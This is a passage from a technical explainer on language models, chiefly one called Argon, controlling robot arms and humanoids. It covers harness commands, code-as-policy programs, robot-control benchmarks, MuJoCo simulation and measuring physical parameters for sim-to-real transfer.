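| 10 | `grasp` at (24, −7) | The gripper is holding the napkin. |
| 11 | `place` at (30, 3), 10 cm above the table | The gripper lets go of the napkin above the mug. |
| 12 | `look_at` (30, 3) | The napkin is inside the mug. |
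| 13 | `done` | The run ends. |

The failed grasp adds three calls, or about 20 seconds of waiting.

In call 6, the gripper stays at an angle because leveling it could make the wrist hit the table. The remaining lean doesn't matter much, because an empty mug of this shape rocks upright from any lean under about 40° if its weight is evenly spread.

The mug also shifts as it rocks upright, by about 2 cm in this case. If Argon had skipped call 8 and used the position where the gripper let go, it would have dropped the napkin near the rim. Setting the grid to the rim's height avoids the error from the deprojection example.

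Argon calls `done` only after a picture shows the napkin in the mug. An empty gripper isn't enough evidence, because the napkin could have landed on the table.

### What "zero-shot" leaves out

In this run, Argon recognises the mug and the napkin, determines that the mug has to be set upright first, locates the mouth of the mug and chooses where to grip. It also uses each picture to check whether the last movement worked.

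The harness contains most of the knowledge about this particular arm, including where the camera is, which joint angles put the gripper at a given point, how much lag counts as contact and how to tell when a grasp has failed. To draw the green line, it may also need software that finds the object's outline, though Rao doesn't explain this step.

The prompt also includes practical advice to hover before a difficult grasp, use a slanted approach for certain grasps and look again after a failure. An engineer has already worked out these rules, so Argon only has to apply them to the scene.

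"Zero-shot" therefore describes how little training the task needs, but the developer may still have a lot of preparation to do. Moving to a different arm means recalibrating the camera, replacing the joint geometry and probably adjusting values such as the 12 mm of lag. A new task on the same arm may require changing only one sentence in the prompt, if the commands cover it. Rao's list should be enough for stacking two cups, but wiping a table would be harder because none of the commands keeps steady pressure on a surface.

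The term "zero-shot" can also cover different divisions of work between the model and the robot's software. In Graesser and Xia's 2025 example, a general model wrote code to put a banana in a bowl. They called this zero-shot because it needed no additional training. The model planned using two functions in the robot's software, one that found a named object and another that returned a suitable grasp. Argon has to work out more of the scene from the image itself.

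The term "zero-shot" is less clear when the prompt includes examples. Graesser and Xia also put ten demonstrations into the model's prompt to help a two-armed robot fold a dress. Nobody retrained the model, but it had seen examples of the task, so this wasn't strictly zero-shot. Written examples can help too. When Hu and colleagues added instructions with sample gripper positions, success on five simulated tasks rose from 62% to 76% with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 68% to 74% with GPT-5.6 Sol. For a developer who just wants the mug upright, a few examples are worth trying even if the result no longer counts as zero-shot.

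Some agents can control a robot without a custom harness. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 access to ROS 2, widely used software that connects a robot's sensors, motors and programs. The agent had no special commands like Rao's `grasp`, but it succeeded in 99% of attempts on one simulated benchmark and 87% on another.

That result weakens the case for spending weeks on a harness if the robot already runs ROS 2. However, the agent built much of what it was missing. In about 96% of attempts, it wrote its own software to control movements such as opening the gripper. In Rao's approach, the developer writes that software and can test each command before Argon uses it, which seems safer for a first attempt on a real arm.

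### Recognising common failures

Many failures look the same at first, because the gripper closes and comes up empty. The pattern over several attempts usually reveals the cause.

| Problem | How it shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Bad calibration | Grasps keep missing by a similar distance, in the same direction relative to the gripper. | Recalibrate the camera and check that its mount is tight. |
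| Wrong plane height | Grasps work near the centre of the picture and miss by more towards the edges. | Set the grid to the object's height, or centre the object before measuring. |
| Hidden object | Argon reuses an old position or chooses the wrong object. | Move the gripper away and take another picture. |
| Slipping | The gripper reports that it is holding something, then reports that it isn't. | Grip closer to the middle and move more slowly. |
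| Delay | Grasps miss only when something has moved since the last picture. | Wait for the object to stop, or use faster software for that movement. |
| Finishing early | Argon calls `done` before the task is complete. | Require a new picture of the finished task first. |

Even a small calibration error can make the arm miss. If the camera is 18.5 cm above the plane and its angle is off by 2°, positions shift by about 6 mm. The drawn brackets may also not line up with the real jaws in the picture, which is easy to check before the arm moves. Because the camera is on the wrist, turning the wrist 180° before taking the picture should reverse the direction of the miss.

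Hidden objects are a particular problem for a wrist camera, since whatever the gripper is holding can cover the place where it needs to go. In one real-world test by Hu and colleagues, the gripper blocked the robot's view of a mark it was wiping off a table, so the model moved the gripper aside after a few wipes to check. A developer can make such checks more reliable by requiring them in the prompt or by adding a second camera that sees the whole table.

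The model can also misidentify a visible object. The same robot once failed to turn on a lamp because it reached for the silver stem instead of pulling the chain, which was also silver. In the simulated tests by Li and colleagues, choosing the wrong object or location was the largest source of the model's errors, and declaring success too early was another major one. If the gripper picks up the wrong object, the server can still report a successful grasp because the gripper is holding something, and only the picture shows the mistake.

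The arm can often recover from a slip if the harness keeps checking the gripper after the grasp. When a basket lid slipped out of the gripper in Hu and colleagues' tests, the model tried again and finished the task. Rao's `grasp_failed` status covers a grasp that fails immediately. If an object falls later, Argon has to detect the change in the "holding" value, so the prompt should tell it to check that value before every placement.

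Delay is the hardest of these problems to fix with a better prompt. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Argon on two versions of 54 difficult simulated tasks. It solved 15 when the simulation paused while Argon was thinking, but only 5 when the simulation kept running.

A faster model can help. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra took 8.7 seconds per question, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a smaller model, took 0.28 seconds. The smaller model made more mistakes on their questions about robot pictures, but their harness used it to complete four of five simulated tasks in which a robot picked up objects from a moving conveyor.

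## Writing code for robot tasks, and how well models do it

Argon can also write a program that runs on the developer's computer and carries out all or much of a task. The program looks for objects, chooses between actions and repeats movements without calling the model each time. Researchers call this method "code as policy" because the program serves as the robot's policy.

### From single commands to a program

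The model first needs a documented interface, which lists the functions it may call, the inputs each one takes and the result it returns. Some functions handle perception, such as finding an object. Others move the robot or report its state, such as whether the gripper is holding something. The developer puts this documentation in the prompt along with the task.

Suppose the task is to put all the wooden blocks on a table into a tray. A model might write a program like this invented one, in which `stop` ends the run:

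```
misses = 0
while misses < 3:
    blocks = find_blocks(outside="tray")
    if blocks is empty:
        stop("All blocks are in the tray")
    grasp(nearest(blocks))
    if gripper_is_holding():
        place_in("tray")
        misses = 0
    else:
        misses = misses + 1
stop("Three misses in a row")
```

The program searches the table again before every grasp, so the model can write it without being given the number of blocks or their positions. If a block falls back onto the table on its way to the tray, the next search finds it. If a grasp fails, the program tries again, and it ends the run after three failures in a row.

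Writing a program to move ten blocks takes one call to the model, while moving them one command at a time would take about 30 calls, with a look, a grasp and a placement for each block. At Argon's launch speed, those 30 calls would mean about three and a half minutes of waiting.

The drawback is that the model has to anticipate problems before the robot moves. In the example, if something obstructs the camera, the search finds no blocks and the program reports success. If the same block keeps slipping out of the gripper after the check, the counter returns to zero each time and the loop never ends. A model that received a picture after every movement might notice both problems.

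Many systems therefore alternate between the two approaches. The model writes a short program, checks the result and writes the next one. In *MoCaP* (2026), a system for mobile robots with arms, a failed action stops the rest of the program and returns a description of the fault. If the arm can't get into position, for instance, the robot skips the grasp and the model can try something else.

The programs can also contain some reasoning about the scene. In Graesser and Xia's banana example from 2025, Gemini 2.5 checks that the robot has found the bowl before going further, then adds 3 cm to the bowl's measured height to decide where to let go. In a second solution, the right arm can't reach the bowl, so the model has the left arm move it closer.

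The arm prompt from the previous section resembles this method. Rao labels its commands "Code-as-Policies Primitives", and the sample lines store the result of one command and pass it to the next. Rao doesn't say whether the server also accepts loops and conditions, so a developer who wants them will have to add them.

### From Code as Policies to the 2025 Gemini tests

The name comes from *Code as Policies*, a 2022 paper in which Jacky Liang and colleagues had language models write robot programs out of perception and control functions. *CaP-X* points out that early systems like this relied on functions that people had designed for particular tasks. One such function, `stack_objs_in_order()`, stacks a whole list of objects. A model using it has to supply only the list, so a success reveals little about the model's own ability.

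In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team tested a more demanding version on ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot. The robot's interface could move, open and close each gripper and report the robot's state. There was no separate program for recognising objects, so the Gemini model had to find them in the images and choose where to grasp. After each piece of code ran, the model received new images and could change its plan.

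The team compared Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model, with Gemini Robotics-ER, a version with extra training in understanding physical scenes. Each model tried seven simulated tasks in two ways. In the first, it wrote code without examples. In the second, its prompt contained ten demonstrations of the task. The table gives success rates over 50 trials per task.

| Simulated task | Flash, code only | Flash, ten examples | ER, code only | ER, ten examples |
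|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a banana | 34% | 94% | 86% | 96% |
| Put a banana in a bowl | 54% | 90% | 84% | 96% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 46% | 36% | 72% | 74% |
| Put a bowl on a rack | 24% | 16% | 60% | 36% |
| Pass a banana between the arms | 26% | 94% | 54% | 96% |
| Fill a fruit bowl | 4% | 0% | 16% | 4% |
| Pack a toy in a box and close it | 0% | 26% | 0% | 54% |
| Average | 27% | 51% | 53% | 65% |

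Examples helped most with tasks that need precise movements from both arms. They lowered performance on the bowl and rack task, and neither model did well on the fruit bowl task. With examples, the models also wrote a series of gripper positions instead of code, so the change in output format may explain part of the difference.

The tests on a real ALOHA 2 were much smaller. With code alone, Gemini Robotics-ER passed the banana between the arms in 3 of 10 trials, wiped a surface in 4 of 9 and folded a dress in 0 of 9. With ten examples, it succeeded in 7 of 10, 6 of 9 and 5 of 9 trials respectively. Two or three lucky trials could change these success rates a lot, but the improvement from zero folded dresses to five is unlikely to be luck alone.

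### What makes a coding agent succeed

By 2026 researchers were testing which parts of the setup matter. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning* (Fu, 2026), a Berkeley doctoral dissertation, covers three ways to make robot learning less dependent on expensive robot data. The first is to train models on recorded robot movements, including a model that can copy a demonstration placed in its prompt. The second is to generate training data without a person steering a robot. The third is to use coding agents, and this part is built around *CaP-X*.

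*CaP-X* compared 12 models on seven simulated tasks, from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms, with 100 trials of each task in each setting. Seven of the researchers also wrote programs using the same functions as the models, and their programs succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average. No model matched that rate when it had to write one program from simple functions without examples, though the researchers had the advantage that they could test and debug their code first.

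The researchers tested functions at several levels of abstraction. At the highest level, a single function performed a complete action such as a grasp, and the simulator supplied every object's exact position. At the next level, the positions came from ordinary camera and depth images. At the lowest level, the model had to combine separate functions for steps such as outlining an object in the image and working out joint angles. Average success fell with each drop in level. Lower-level functions caused more programs to crash, but crashes explain only part of the decline.

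Ready-made functions also limit what the robot can do. When given simpler functions, models sometimes wrote their own backup methods for finding an object, which a fixed `grasp` function wouldn't allow. A developer could provide a reliable ready-made function for each common action and simpler functions for anything else.

Feedback in the form of the program's printed output and error messages helped most models, but adding the camera picture made the results worse than text alone. *CaP-X* suggests this happened because models had rarely trained on code and pictures of physical tasks together. The best results came from having a vision model compare the pictures before and after each step and describe the changes in words.

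That seems to count against Rao's harness, which returns a picture after every command. But the strongest models in *CaP-X* were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are at least a year old, and the pictures they were given didn't have Rao's centimetre grid. Argon may well do better with pictures. If it keeps misjudging them, developers could easily try adding a written description of each change.

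Short comments from a person can help too. In one real-world example, a robot missed an apple, and the user typed that it had "grasped the apple too high". The model changed its code, and the robot picked up the apple on the second attempt.

Gemini 3 Pro did better with simple functions, several turns and written descriptions than with ready-made functions and a single turn. The researchers then built an agent that added to this setup a library of nine helper functions taken from earlier successful programs. At each turn, the agent also generated nine candidate programs and merged them into one. It did about as well as the human programs, or better, on four of the seven tasks. Generating nine candidates takes at least nine times as many model calls per turn, so the helper functions are a cheaper first step for a developer who pays for Argon by the token.

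*CaP-X* also tested the agent against π0.5, a VLA, on 30 simulated tasks with changes that π0.5 had not trained on. When the instructions named a different object, the agent succeeded in 14% to 18% of attempts in each group of tasks, compared with at most 1% for π0.5. When objects swapped places, π0.5 did better in two of the three groups. Both failed most of the time, so neither was reliable.

### Less help and stricter checking

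*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave the model less help. The simulated robot had two arms and colour cameras, but no depth sensor, object detector or software to suggest grasps. The model had to pick matching points in the camera images and decide where the gripper should go, while the interface did the geometry and planned the arm's path. The model could call functions one at a time or combine them in Python programs.

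The benchmark has 25 tasks, including stacking, handing over objects and using tools. Nine combinations of model and harness tried each task three times, for 675 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex coding tool, had the highest success rate at 73.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 49.3%. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 20%, and the lowest rate was 2.7%. The paper appeared in September, before Argon's general release.

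GPT-6 Astra solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once in three attempts at each. If its failures had been spread evenly, it would have solved 24 or 25. The failures were concentrated in a few tasks, and running the same setup again is unlikely to solve those. Each task used the same starting scene every time, so the results don't show how well a model performs when the objects are somewhere else.

Some attempts failed even though the arm moved as the model specified, because the gripper position wasn't lined up with the object or the object slipped out later. Models also misjudged whether they had finished. Lyu and colleagues could measure this because a separate program checked the result without reporting back to the model. Developers can do the same by checking the final scene independently of Argon's `done` command.

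The harness also affected the results. Claude Opus 5 solved 19 tasks at least once with the researchers' own harness, but only 14 with Anthropic's Claude Code. Its overall success rates were closer, at 49.3% and 45.3%.

Agents that write code are still slow if they keep stopping to look and revise. GPT-6 Astra had the shortest median time of the nine combinations, at about eight minutes per attempt. Gemini 3.6 Flash was the cheapest, at $52 for 75 attempts, but only 15 succeeded, so each success cost about $3.50.

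### Argon against other models

The most direct comparison of Argon with its rivals comes from RoboColiseum, a platform that tests robot control in simulation. It released its results on 20 October, according to *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from another Chinese outlet, 新智元, gives more of the results. Four models used the same control framework and instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28%, GPT-6 Astra scored 75.99%, and Argon finished last, behind GPT-6.1 Sol.

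Argon did especially well at sorting parcels, a task with many steps, and handled disturbances better than GPT-6.1 Sol. Noisy or partly blocked camera images lowered all four models' scores, but Argon's fell less than either GPT model's.

All four models scored higher than specialised robot policies on following instructions and understanding space. On general manipulation, which included opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves, all four scored lower than Paimon, a specialised policy. In one test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a hint to hold the pot by the handles, the robot lifted it steadily with both hands. Developers can add hints like this to a prompt in a few seconds, so it makes sense to try them before changing models.

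RoboColiseum also tested the framework with less information given to the model. Without reports of how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. In a separate test with four layouts of a block-fitting task, the full system solved all four. Without a history of its earlier steps, it solved two, and in the others it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed placement. Rao's harness reports the gripper's position after each command, and comparing this with the requested position would give Argon similar feedback on movement errors.

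Models have improved quickly since then, including on real robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF with 16 tasks for two-armed robots. XDOF runs it on YAM arms, apparently the type in Rao's video, and repeats each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

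In November, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked language models first and second in the company's index of robot-control systems, ahead of every specialised policy. This doesn't necessarily contradict RoboColiseum, since the index combines different benchmarks and includes models released after October. Playground credits GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 with the recent gains, but warns that robots are still slow and most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

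With rankings changing this quickly, a developer who writes a new harness has good reason to make the model easy to replace.

### A simulated humanoid

A humanoid is harder to control than a table-mounted arm because it has to walk, look around and use two hands. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. As coding agents, the models could write and run programs to control the robot and save files for later use.

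Each model first had five practice episodes per task, each in a new scene. Artificial Analysis kept only the notes and code the model had written. The model then worked in ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details, starting each with a fresh copy of those files. Because of the practice, this is zero-shot control only in the looser sense.

The ten tasks fall into four groups:

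- **Reasoning:** play a given melody on a toy piano, deliver checkmate in one move, and add a number on an abacus.
- **Carrying:** move a box to a shelf, put a dish in a dishwasher, and load laundry into a washing machine.
- **Assembly and tools:** fit a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor, pour water through a coffee dripper, and water plants.
- **Walking:** reach a goal without moving a package.

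GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, their scores were 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7 out of 100. Argon is not among these top three, so the result is better evidence of what language models can do with a humanoid than of Argon's own ability.

Results varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of the piano, abacus, conveyor and walking tasks, but in only 21 of 60 episodes of the other six. No model put any laundry in the washing machine, and all the models together put only five dishes in the rack in 90 episodes. For a developer, the results on the task most like their own are therefore more useful than the average.

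The conveyor result suggests progress. In March, *CaP-X* described robot programs as unreliable for inserting parts and pouring, because these tasks need constant small corrections. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra fitted the part onto the cart in all ten episodes. The simulator and the part were different, though, so the two findings aren't directly comparable.

Lower-level control software matters for humanoids too. In its own robot tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a trained controller or use simple tools for orientation. In the simulated test, every model completed every walking episode, probably because ready-made software kept the robot balanced.

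### What Argon's ERQA score measures

Google's main number for Argon's physical reasoning is its score on ERQA (Embodied Reasoning Question Answering), a test of 400 multiple-choice questions about still pictures. The Gemini Robotics Team introduced ERQA in the same 2025 report as the code tests and checked the answers by hand. In one question, the picture shows a wrench near a screw, and the model has to choose which way to move the wrench so that it is ready to turn the screw. The possible answers include "forward and right" and "up and left".

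| Type of question | Number |
|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | 84 |
| Choosing an action | 72 |
| Following or predicting a path | 66 |
| Judging the state of something | 55 |
| Reasoning about a task | 38 |
| Combining several views | 37 |
| Pointing | 34 |
| Other | 14 |

About 28% of the questions include more than one picture, and these tend to be harder. In February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental scored 48.3%, or 54.8% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Rao reports 87% for Argon "using pure reasoning", which presumably means without running code or using other tools, and says this is higher than any other frontier model's score. With 400 questions, chance alone can shift a score by about three percentage points either way, so a small lead may not reflect a real difference. The questions have also been public since 2025, so some may be in models' training data.

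ERQA leaves out most of what makes robot control difficult. The model doesn't have to control the camera or allow for friction, weight or a slipping grip, and the scene doesn't change while it produces an answer. Choosing "forward and left" from a list is also much easier than giving a position to within a few millimetres.

Errors can also add up during a task. If a task needed ten correct judgements in a row, and each had an 87% chance of being right, the task would succeed only about 25% of the time. This is only an illustration, because many decisions in a real task are easier than an ERQA question, and a robot that checks its work can correct some mistakes. But ERQA doesn't measure the number of steps in a task or the chance to recover from mistakes, and both affect the result.

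Argon finished last of four at controlling robots in RoboColiseum, a week after Rao reported that it led all frontier models on ERQA. A framework designed for Argon might have changed that order, but its ERQA score didn't predict how well it would control robots compared with the others.

The 2025 tests still give reason to take the score seriously. With the same robot and interface, zero-shot code success rose from 27% to 53% after extra training in understanding scenes. The Gemini Robotics Team saw this as evidence of a strong link between embodied reasoning and control. But the evidence comes from only two models, and the interface relied on the model to find objects and choose grasps, which Gemini Robotics-ER had been trained to do.

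The questions also resemble decisions that robots often get wrong, such as which object an instruction refers to or whether a step has worked. A model that can't answer them from a clear picture will probably struggle to control a robot arm, so ERQA is useful for deciding which models to try first. For a developer's own task, even 20 trials on the robot would be more informative.

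## Building a simulation and practising in it

A real robot can practise only as fast as its motors move, and someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. In a simulation, a program resets the scene instantly and dropped objects do no damage. Building the simulation has usually been the slow part, because an engineer had to model each object, set its physical properties and write much of the control code by hand. Antipov thinks the new part of Google's approach is automating that work, since roboticists have trained robots in simulators for years.

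### From a photograph to a moving robot

Suppose an arm has to open a kitchen drawer. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Capture the scene. The developer photographs the drawer from several sides or records a video.
2. Recover the geometry and scale. Argon estimates the shape, size and position of each object.
3. Add joints and physical properties. The drawer needs a sliding joint, a limit on how far it opens, a mass and some friction.
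4. Check the simulation against real measurements. The developer pulls the real drawer and adjusts the simulated one until they behave alike.
5. Practise. The simulated arm tries to open the drawer, a program scores each attempt, and Argon changes the movement.
6. Transfer the movement to the real arm, slowly at first.
7. Correct it from real outcomes. If the gripper keeps slipping off the handle, Argon changes the grasp, the simulation or both.

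Rao describes Argon's digital twins as "physically calibrated", which implies the fourth step. That step is also the easiest to skip, because a simulation still runs normally when its friction values are wrong.

A MuJoCo scene is a text file, so a language model can write one. This invented fragment describes the drawer:

```
<body name="drawer" pos="0.40 0 0.10">
  <joint type="slide" axis="-1 0 0" range="0 0.25"
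         damping="4" frictionloss="1.5"/>
  <geom type="box" size="0.15 0.20 0.05" mass="1.2"/>
</body>
```

MuJoCo measures a box from its centre, so this drawer is 30 cm deep, 40 cm wide and 10 cm high. It slides towards the robot and stops after 25 cm. The other numbers are its mass in kilograms and two kinds of resistance. `frictionloss` is a constant drag in newtons, and `damping` is a drag that grows with speed.

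Argon could estimate the drawer's position, height and width from photographs. The handle suggests that the drawer slides, but the cabinet hides the drawer's depth and the stop that limits its travel. Photographs also don't show its mass or resistance.

### What each input leaves out

The table compares the three kinds of input that Rao names.

| Input | What it shows well | What it leaves open |
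|---|---|---|
| Robot cameras | The scene as the robot will see it, with real distances if the robot records how far the camera moved | Mass, friction, stiffness, and the backs and insides of objects |
| First-person human video | How things move, such as which way a door swings, and the order of the steps | Real distances, the force of the person's grip, and whatever the hands cover |
| Paper sketch | The parts, how they connect, and any dimensions written on the page | Exact shapes, materials and almost all the physics |

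Scale is a problem for any single photograph. A mug 8 cm tall and 40 cm from the lens looks the same as one 16 cm tall and 80 cm away. An object of known size in the picture solves this, and so does a second picture from a known distance to the side:

`distance = focal length × sideways movement ÷ shift in the picture`

With the focal length of 0.9 image widths from the earlier wrist-camera example, if the wrist moves 4 cm sideways and the drawer handle shifts by 0.18 image widths in the image, the handle is 0.9 × 4 ÷ 0.18 = 20 cm away. Misjudging the shift by 0.01 image widths changes the calculated distance by about 1 cm. Moving the wrist 8 cm instead of 4 halves the distance error.

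A robot can use this method because its joint sensors track the camera's movement. The movement of a camera on a person's head is unknown unless the device records it. The video makes up for this by showing the joints of objects in use. For example, two seconds of somebody opening a cupboard will show which side the hinge is on, which a still picture may not.

Argon can fill some gaps from general knowledge. For example, it may estimate that a ceramic mug weighs about 300 g, which is a fair starting value. The weight of a closed milk carton is harder to estimate, because a full one weighs about a kilogram and an empty one a few dozen grams, but they look identical from outside.

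Sketches are most useful for things that don't exist yet, such as a planned holder for a robot's tools. The developer can choose the material and dimensions, try the holder in simulation and change the drawing before building it. If the object already exists, someone still has to measure it.

### What MuJoCo computes

MuJoCo, short for "multi-joint dynamics with contact", calculates how connected objects move when forces act on them. It stores the position and speed of every joint. At each time step, which is two thousandths of a second by default, it works out where all the parts are and which of them touch. It then finds the accelerations that satisfy this equation:

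`M·a + c = τ + Jᵀ·f`

Here `a` is the list of joint accelerations, and `M` describes how much mass each joint has to move and how that mass is spread out. `c` covers gravity and the effects of rotation, and `τ` covers motors, springs and damping. `f` contains the forces from contacts, joint limits and dry friction, and `Jᵀ` converts them into their effects on the joints.

MuJoCo then updates the speeds and positions:

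`new speed = old speed + acceleration × time step`

`new position = old position + new speed × time step`

It repeats this 500 times for each simulated second. For the drawer, which has one horizontal joint, the first equation becomes much simpler while the drawer slides open:

`mass × acceleration = pull − frictionloss − damping × speed`

If the gripper pulls with 3.7 newtons while the drawer moves at 0.25 m/s, the acceleration is (3.7 − 1.5 − 4 × 0.25) ÷ 1.2 = 1 m/s². After one time step, the drawer moves at 0.252 m/s and is half a millimetre further out.

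Contacts are harder to calculate than sliding joints. When two surfaces touch, friction can resist sideways motion only up to a limit, which is the friction coefficient times the force pressing the surfaces together. Two jaws holding a 300 g mug by its sides therefore each need to squeeze with at least:

`squeeze = weight ÷ (2 × friction coefficient)`

The mug weighs about 2.9 newtons. At MuJoCo's default friction coefficient of 1, a grip of 1.5 newtons per jaw is enough to hold it. If the real coefficient is 0.3, each jaw needs 4.9 newtons. An arm that practises with 2 newtons per jaw will then succeed every time in the default simulation but drop the real mug.

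Other defaults can cause trouble. If the file gives no mass for an object, MuJoCo assumes the object is as dense as water, so a crumpled napkin modelled as a 5 cm ball would weigh 65 g, whereas a real paper napkin weighs a few grams.

Hollow objects need special care because MuJoCo replaces a detailed 3D shape with its convex hull for collisions. The convex hull is the shape that tightly stretched film would make around the object, so a mug copied from a scan gets an invisible lid, and the napkin lands on top. Developers usually solve this by building the mug from several simple pieces around an empty middle. A drawer that has to hold things also needs a bottom and four sides instead of the single block above. Argon can write these pieces, but a developer should test the simulated mug by dropping something into it before starting any practice.

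Many practice runs can happen at once. Google DeepMind and Nvidia have developed MuJoCo-Warp, a version of MuJoCo that runs up to 100 times faster than the standard one, according to Google Cloud's marketing page *Build safe, adaptive physical agents*. The extra speed helps when training a policy on thousands of simulated scenes, but the standard version on an ordinary computer is enough for testing one drawer movement.

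### Measuring what a picture can't show

System identification supplies the numbers that a photograph can't. The developer makes the real object move, records what happens and finds the values with which the simulation does the same. For the drawer, three pulls are enough:

| Pull | Speed | Acceleration | Measured force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and steady | 0.05 m/s | 0 | 1.7 N |
| Fast and steady | 0.25 m/s | 0 | 2.5 N |
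| Speeding up | 0.25 m/s | 1 m/s² | 3.7 N |

The two steady pulls differ by 0.8 newtons and 0.2 m/s, so the damping is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 N·s/m. At the slow speed, damping accounts for 0.2 of the 1.7 newtons, and the remaining 1.5 newtons are constant friction. The third pull takes 1.2 newtons more than the second because the drawer is also accelerating at 1 m/s², so the mass is 1.2 kg.

The choice of measurements matters as much as their number. You couldn't determine the mass from a hundred steady pulls, because mass has no effect at constant speed. Nor could you determine a block's mass from a video of it sliding to a stop. A heavier block presses harder on the table, which increases the friction, but the force needed to stop it increases in the same proportion.

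Most real objects have too many unknown values to solve for one at a time. The usual approach is to run the simulation repeatedly with different values and keep the set that makes this sum smallest:

`error = Σ (measured position − simulated position)²`

The sum runs over all the recorded moments. Argon can write the fitting program, but a person or the robot has to take the measurements. A robot arm can often estimate force from the current in its motors. For a drawer, a luggage scale hooked over the handle also works.

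The fitted values can be wrong even when the simulation matches the measurements. If the scale reads 10% too high, the fitted mass and friction will also be 10% too high, and the simulated drawer will still match every measured pull. The developer can check the values by predicting something that wasn't part of the fit, such as how far the drawer slides after a push, and then testing it on the real drawer.

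### Living with the remaining gap

Even careful measurements don't close the sim-to-real gap completely. Real motors respond after a short delay, cables tug on the arm, and the drawer sticks more in damp weather. MuJoCo leaves out these effects unless somebody adds them.

A common response, which roboticists call domain randomisation, is to have the program draw a new friction value for every practice run, perhaps anywhere from 1 to 3 newtons, instead of looking for one exact value. Argon then looks for a movement that works across the range. This makes the result less sensitive to measurement errors, but the robot may move more slowly or grip harder than a particular drawer requires.

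Varying the scene also prevents the agent from memorising movements for a single layout. If the drawer starts in exactly the same place each time, the agent may end up with a fixed list of movements that fails when the drawer is 3 cm to the left. 机器之心's *具身RSI的真假之争* (2026) compares a simulator's reset button to unlimited saved games, because an agent can explore a task in advance, restart and edit its movements until something works. It asks whether such a robot is improving or only practising the same exam questions.

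A developer can guard against this by moving the objects between runs and reserving some arrangements for a final test. The agent shouldn't see these while it is still changing its movements.

A policy that keeps watching the scene can also handle conditions it didn't practise in. Lin, Humplik and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini only on simulated data to make a four-legged robot push a trolley to a target named in words. On the real robot, the model could reach kinds of targets absent from its training, including a giraffe and a person, and it also succeeded with 10 kg of weights on the trolley. When the target was out of view at the start, it did better than the baseline policy, which in one case pushed the trolley to the wrong target.

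A robot pushing a trolley has time to notice that it has gone off course and change direction. When it throws a bag, it has no control after the release, so either the simulation has to be closer to reality or the robot needs to correct its aim between throws.

### How Apollo learned to play cornhole

Google's cornhole demonstration went from a video of a person playing to a simulation and then to a real robot. According to 何, Argon tracked the swing of the player's arm and mapped the motion to the joints and hand of Apptronik's Apollo 2. It measured the board's exact position with the cameras in the robot's eyes, then built a simulation of the board and the robot's body.

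The human video showed how to throw, and the robot's cameras showed how far the board was from Apollo, so Argon didn't have to work out real distances from the video alone.

Argon then practised in the simulation, adjusting Apollo's posture and swing until the arm moved through a smooth arc. It couldn't copy a person's swing directly, because Apollo's arm has different proportions, joint limits and motors. On the real robot, Argon observed where each throw landed and shifted the release point by a few centimetres. Apollo then threw seven bags in a row into the hole.

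Moving the release point by a few centimetres can make a large difference to where the bag lands. Suppose the hole is 3 m away at the height of the robot's hand, and the hand swings in an arc with a radius of 70 cm. If the bag leaves at 30° above horizontal, it has to travel at about 5.8 m/s to reach the hole. Letting go 3 cm further along the arc makes the launch about 2.5° steeper, and the bag lands about 19 cm further away, which is more than the width of the hole in a standard board (about 15 cm). Google hasn't published the distances or speeds, so these numbers only illustrate the effect.

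At 5.8 m/s, the hand covers those 3 cm in about five milliseconds. If the real fingers open five milliseconds later than the simulated ones, a throw that was perfect in simulation will miss. But if the delay is the same every time, the robot can correct for it after one or two throws by starting to let go earlier. If the delay varied by five milliseconds from throw to throw, the bags would scatter in a way that no single correction could fix.

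The last step can therefore work even when the simulation is slightly wrong. Practice in simulation gets the swing roughly right, and the real throws correct the errors that repeat. Without the simulation, the robot would have to try many swings on the hardware, and a bad swing could damage the arm.

Apollo's throw was zero-shot only in the looser sense, since Argon practised the task in simulation and then used results from real throws to improve the throw. Google hasn't given the total number of throws. As Antipov notes, it also hasn't shown how well the skill works when conditions change, for example if the board is a metre further away.

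何 reports that this method takes only hours, whereas engineers traditionally need weeks to model a simulation by hand. Antipov points out that Google has published no comparison of cost or speed with traditional methods. 何's claim is plausible for the modelling, since Argon can write a scene file in minutes. But that estimate may not include connecting Argon to Apollo's cameras and motors, which another developer would have to do first.

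### Seventy-seven tasks from one photograph

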